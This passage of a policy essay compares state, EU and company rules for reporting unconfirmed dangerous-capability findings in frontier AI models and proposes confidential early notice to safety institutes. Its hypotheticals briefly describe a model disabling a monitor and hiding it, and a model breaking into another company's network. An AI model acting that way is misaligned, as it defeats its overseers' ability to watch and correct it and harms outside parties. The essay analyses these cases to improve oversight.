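The quarterly summaries come closer to covering preliminary findings, because they concern risk and don't require an incident. But a developer only has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and one surprising test score may not count as an assessment. California also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule without the regulator's agreement, which New York and Illinois require.

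The AI Act's two-week rule requires developers to notify the Commission of models with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. A large model would therefore trigger the rule regardless of its hacking ability, and its developer might have to notify the Commission before running any cybersecurity tests. The rule is thus not specifically a duty to report dangerous capabilities, although Pistillo and Stix treat it roughly that way when they criticise two weeks as too slow.

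The EU code also provides for updates to the safety report that developers give the AI Office. OpenAI says it will update a report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something, such as a material change in capabilities after further training, has seriously undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. This condition is the closest match to an unconfirmed capability finding, but OpenAI would first complete a new risk assessment, and a model still in testing may not have a report to update.

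### One model under all four sets of rules

Suppose that in January 2027 a large developer's new model does unexpectedly well on an automated hacking test. The model may have crossed a cybersecurity threshold, but it has harmed nobody, and only staff use it. Expert tests will take four weeks, and the company plans to release the model worldwide in ten weeks. The company sent its latest quarterly risk summaries to the states a week ago.

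No state incident rule applies, since nothing has happened. The EU's incident deadlines don't apply either, and the company has probably already notified the Commission that the model is a large one. The rest of the timeline would be:

| Week | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The test produces a preliminary signal |
| 4 | The company confirms or rejects the finding |
| By 10 | The AI Office receives the safety report, and the public receives a summary of the risk assessment |
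| About 12 | The states receive their next quarterly summaries |

None of these rules would require the company to tell an official about the finding before it was confirmed, and the summaries for the states would arrive after the public could use the model. A state might learn of the finding earlier if a summary were due in week two and the company had finished a relevant assessment and included the result.

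If the model disabled a monitor during ordinary work and hid what it did, and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, its developer would have 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California. If the model instead broke into another company's network without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the state laws might not apply, because the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised. The EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would be more relevant.

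### What companies have promised

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mostly ties outside notification to incidents. After an incident, the company checks whether the law requires a report and whether any other contact with outsiders is "advisable", including under its voluntary commitments. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model crosses a threshold and so treats it as crossing, it doesn't promise to notify anyone.

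The framework also mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight, so the model in the example would probably fall outside it. OpenAI therefore went further than this framework required when it told the US administration, and then the public, about its unconfirmed finding on Astra.

"Advisable" leaves the choice with OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found similar wording, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", in most of the 12 company frameworks it examined, and warned that such wording makes promises hard for outsiders to check. New York's law would make a firm promise of early notice more credible, because it lets the Attorney General seek penalties from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. As with California's law, though, the risk of a fine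 may discourage companies from making that promise.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is newer than OpenAI's framework. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might come across an unconfirmed finding, but hiring one doesn't commit a company to telling the government about it.

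### Private notice first, public statement later

A developer could fill the gap by telling an AI safety institute in confidence within a few days of a serious preliminary signal, then making a public statement once it has confirmed or rejected the finding. In the example, the institute would get almost four weeks to prepare or help with the tests. It could also ask questions, so it would be less likely than the public to misread the result. If the finding was wrong, the developer could correct it without having alarmed its customers.

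California and New York are already setting up confidential channels for summaries of internal risk. Both states must limit who can read the summaries, and both exempt them from public-records requests. Adding a category for unconfirmed capability findings would be a fairly small change.

Sharing test results early could intensify a race between developers, so earlier researchers suggested withholding the details until release. Pistillo and Stix answer that a neutral institute could keep the information from competitors. This helps with rival companies, but not with rival governments or a government that wants to use a new hacking ability itself. A company could reduce the risk from governments by first reporting only the type of capability, the strength of the evidence and the safeguards in place, and not how the model does it.

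Companies may also fear that a regulator or a court will use their notices against them. Pistillo and Stix suggest legal protection for honest reports, and note that the EU gives complete immunity from fines to the first cartel member that supplies enough evidence for an investigation. For the EU's AI Office, which can enforce the law, they suggest a barrier between the staff who receive notices and those who investigate violations. Developers would probably tell the office more if it had this barrier, but the office could do less with the information. An institute without legal powers could only try to persuade a company to add safeguards to a possibly dangerous model. The rules should therefore state in advance when an institute may pass a notice to a regulator, for example if the developer has added no safeguards by an agreed date.

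Confidentiality also makes it easier for a company to delay telling the people who might be harmed. If the company waits for confirmation before making a public statement, it may never make one, as the long uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 suggests. The notice should include a date by which the company will publish a statement, even if the finding is still unconfirmed. The statement should always come before release, because customers and possible victims have a much stronger claim to be told once the model is released.

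Sometimes a company has little reason to keep a finding private. In its public notice about Astra, OpenAI named a general danger without explaining how to carry out an attack, so it warned defenders while attackers probably learned very little. A biological finding may be harder to describe safely, especially if the worrying part is a specific method.

Developers should also publish the number of findings they reject each year, so that outsiders can estimate the false-alarm rate. An institute that had received every notice could check the number.
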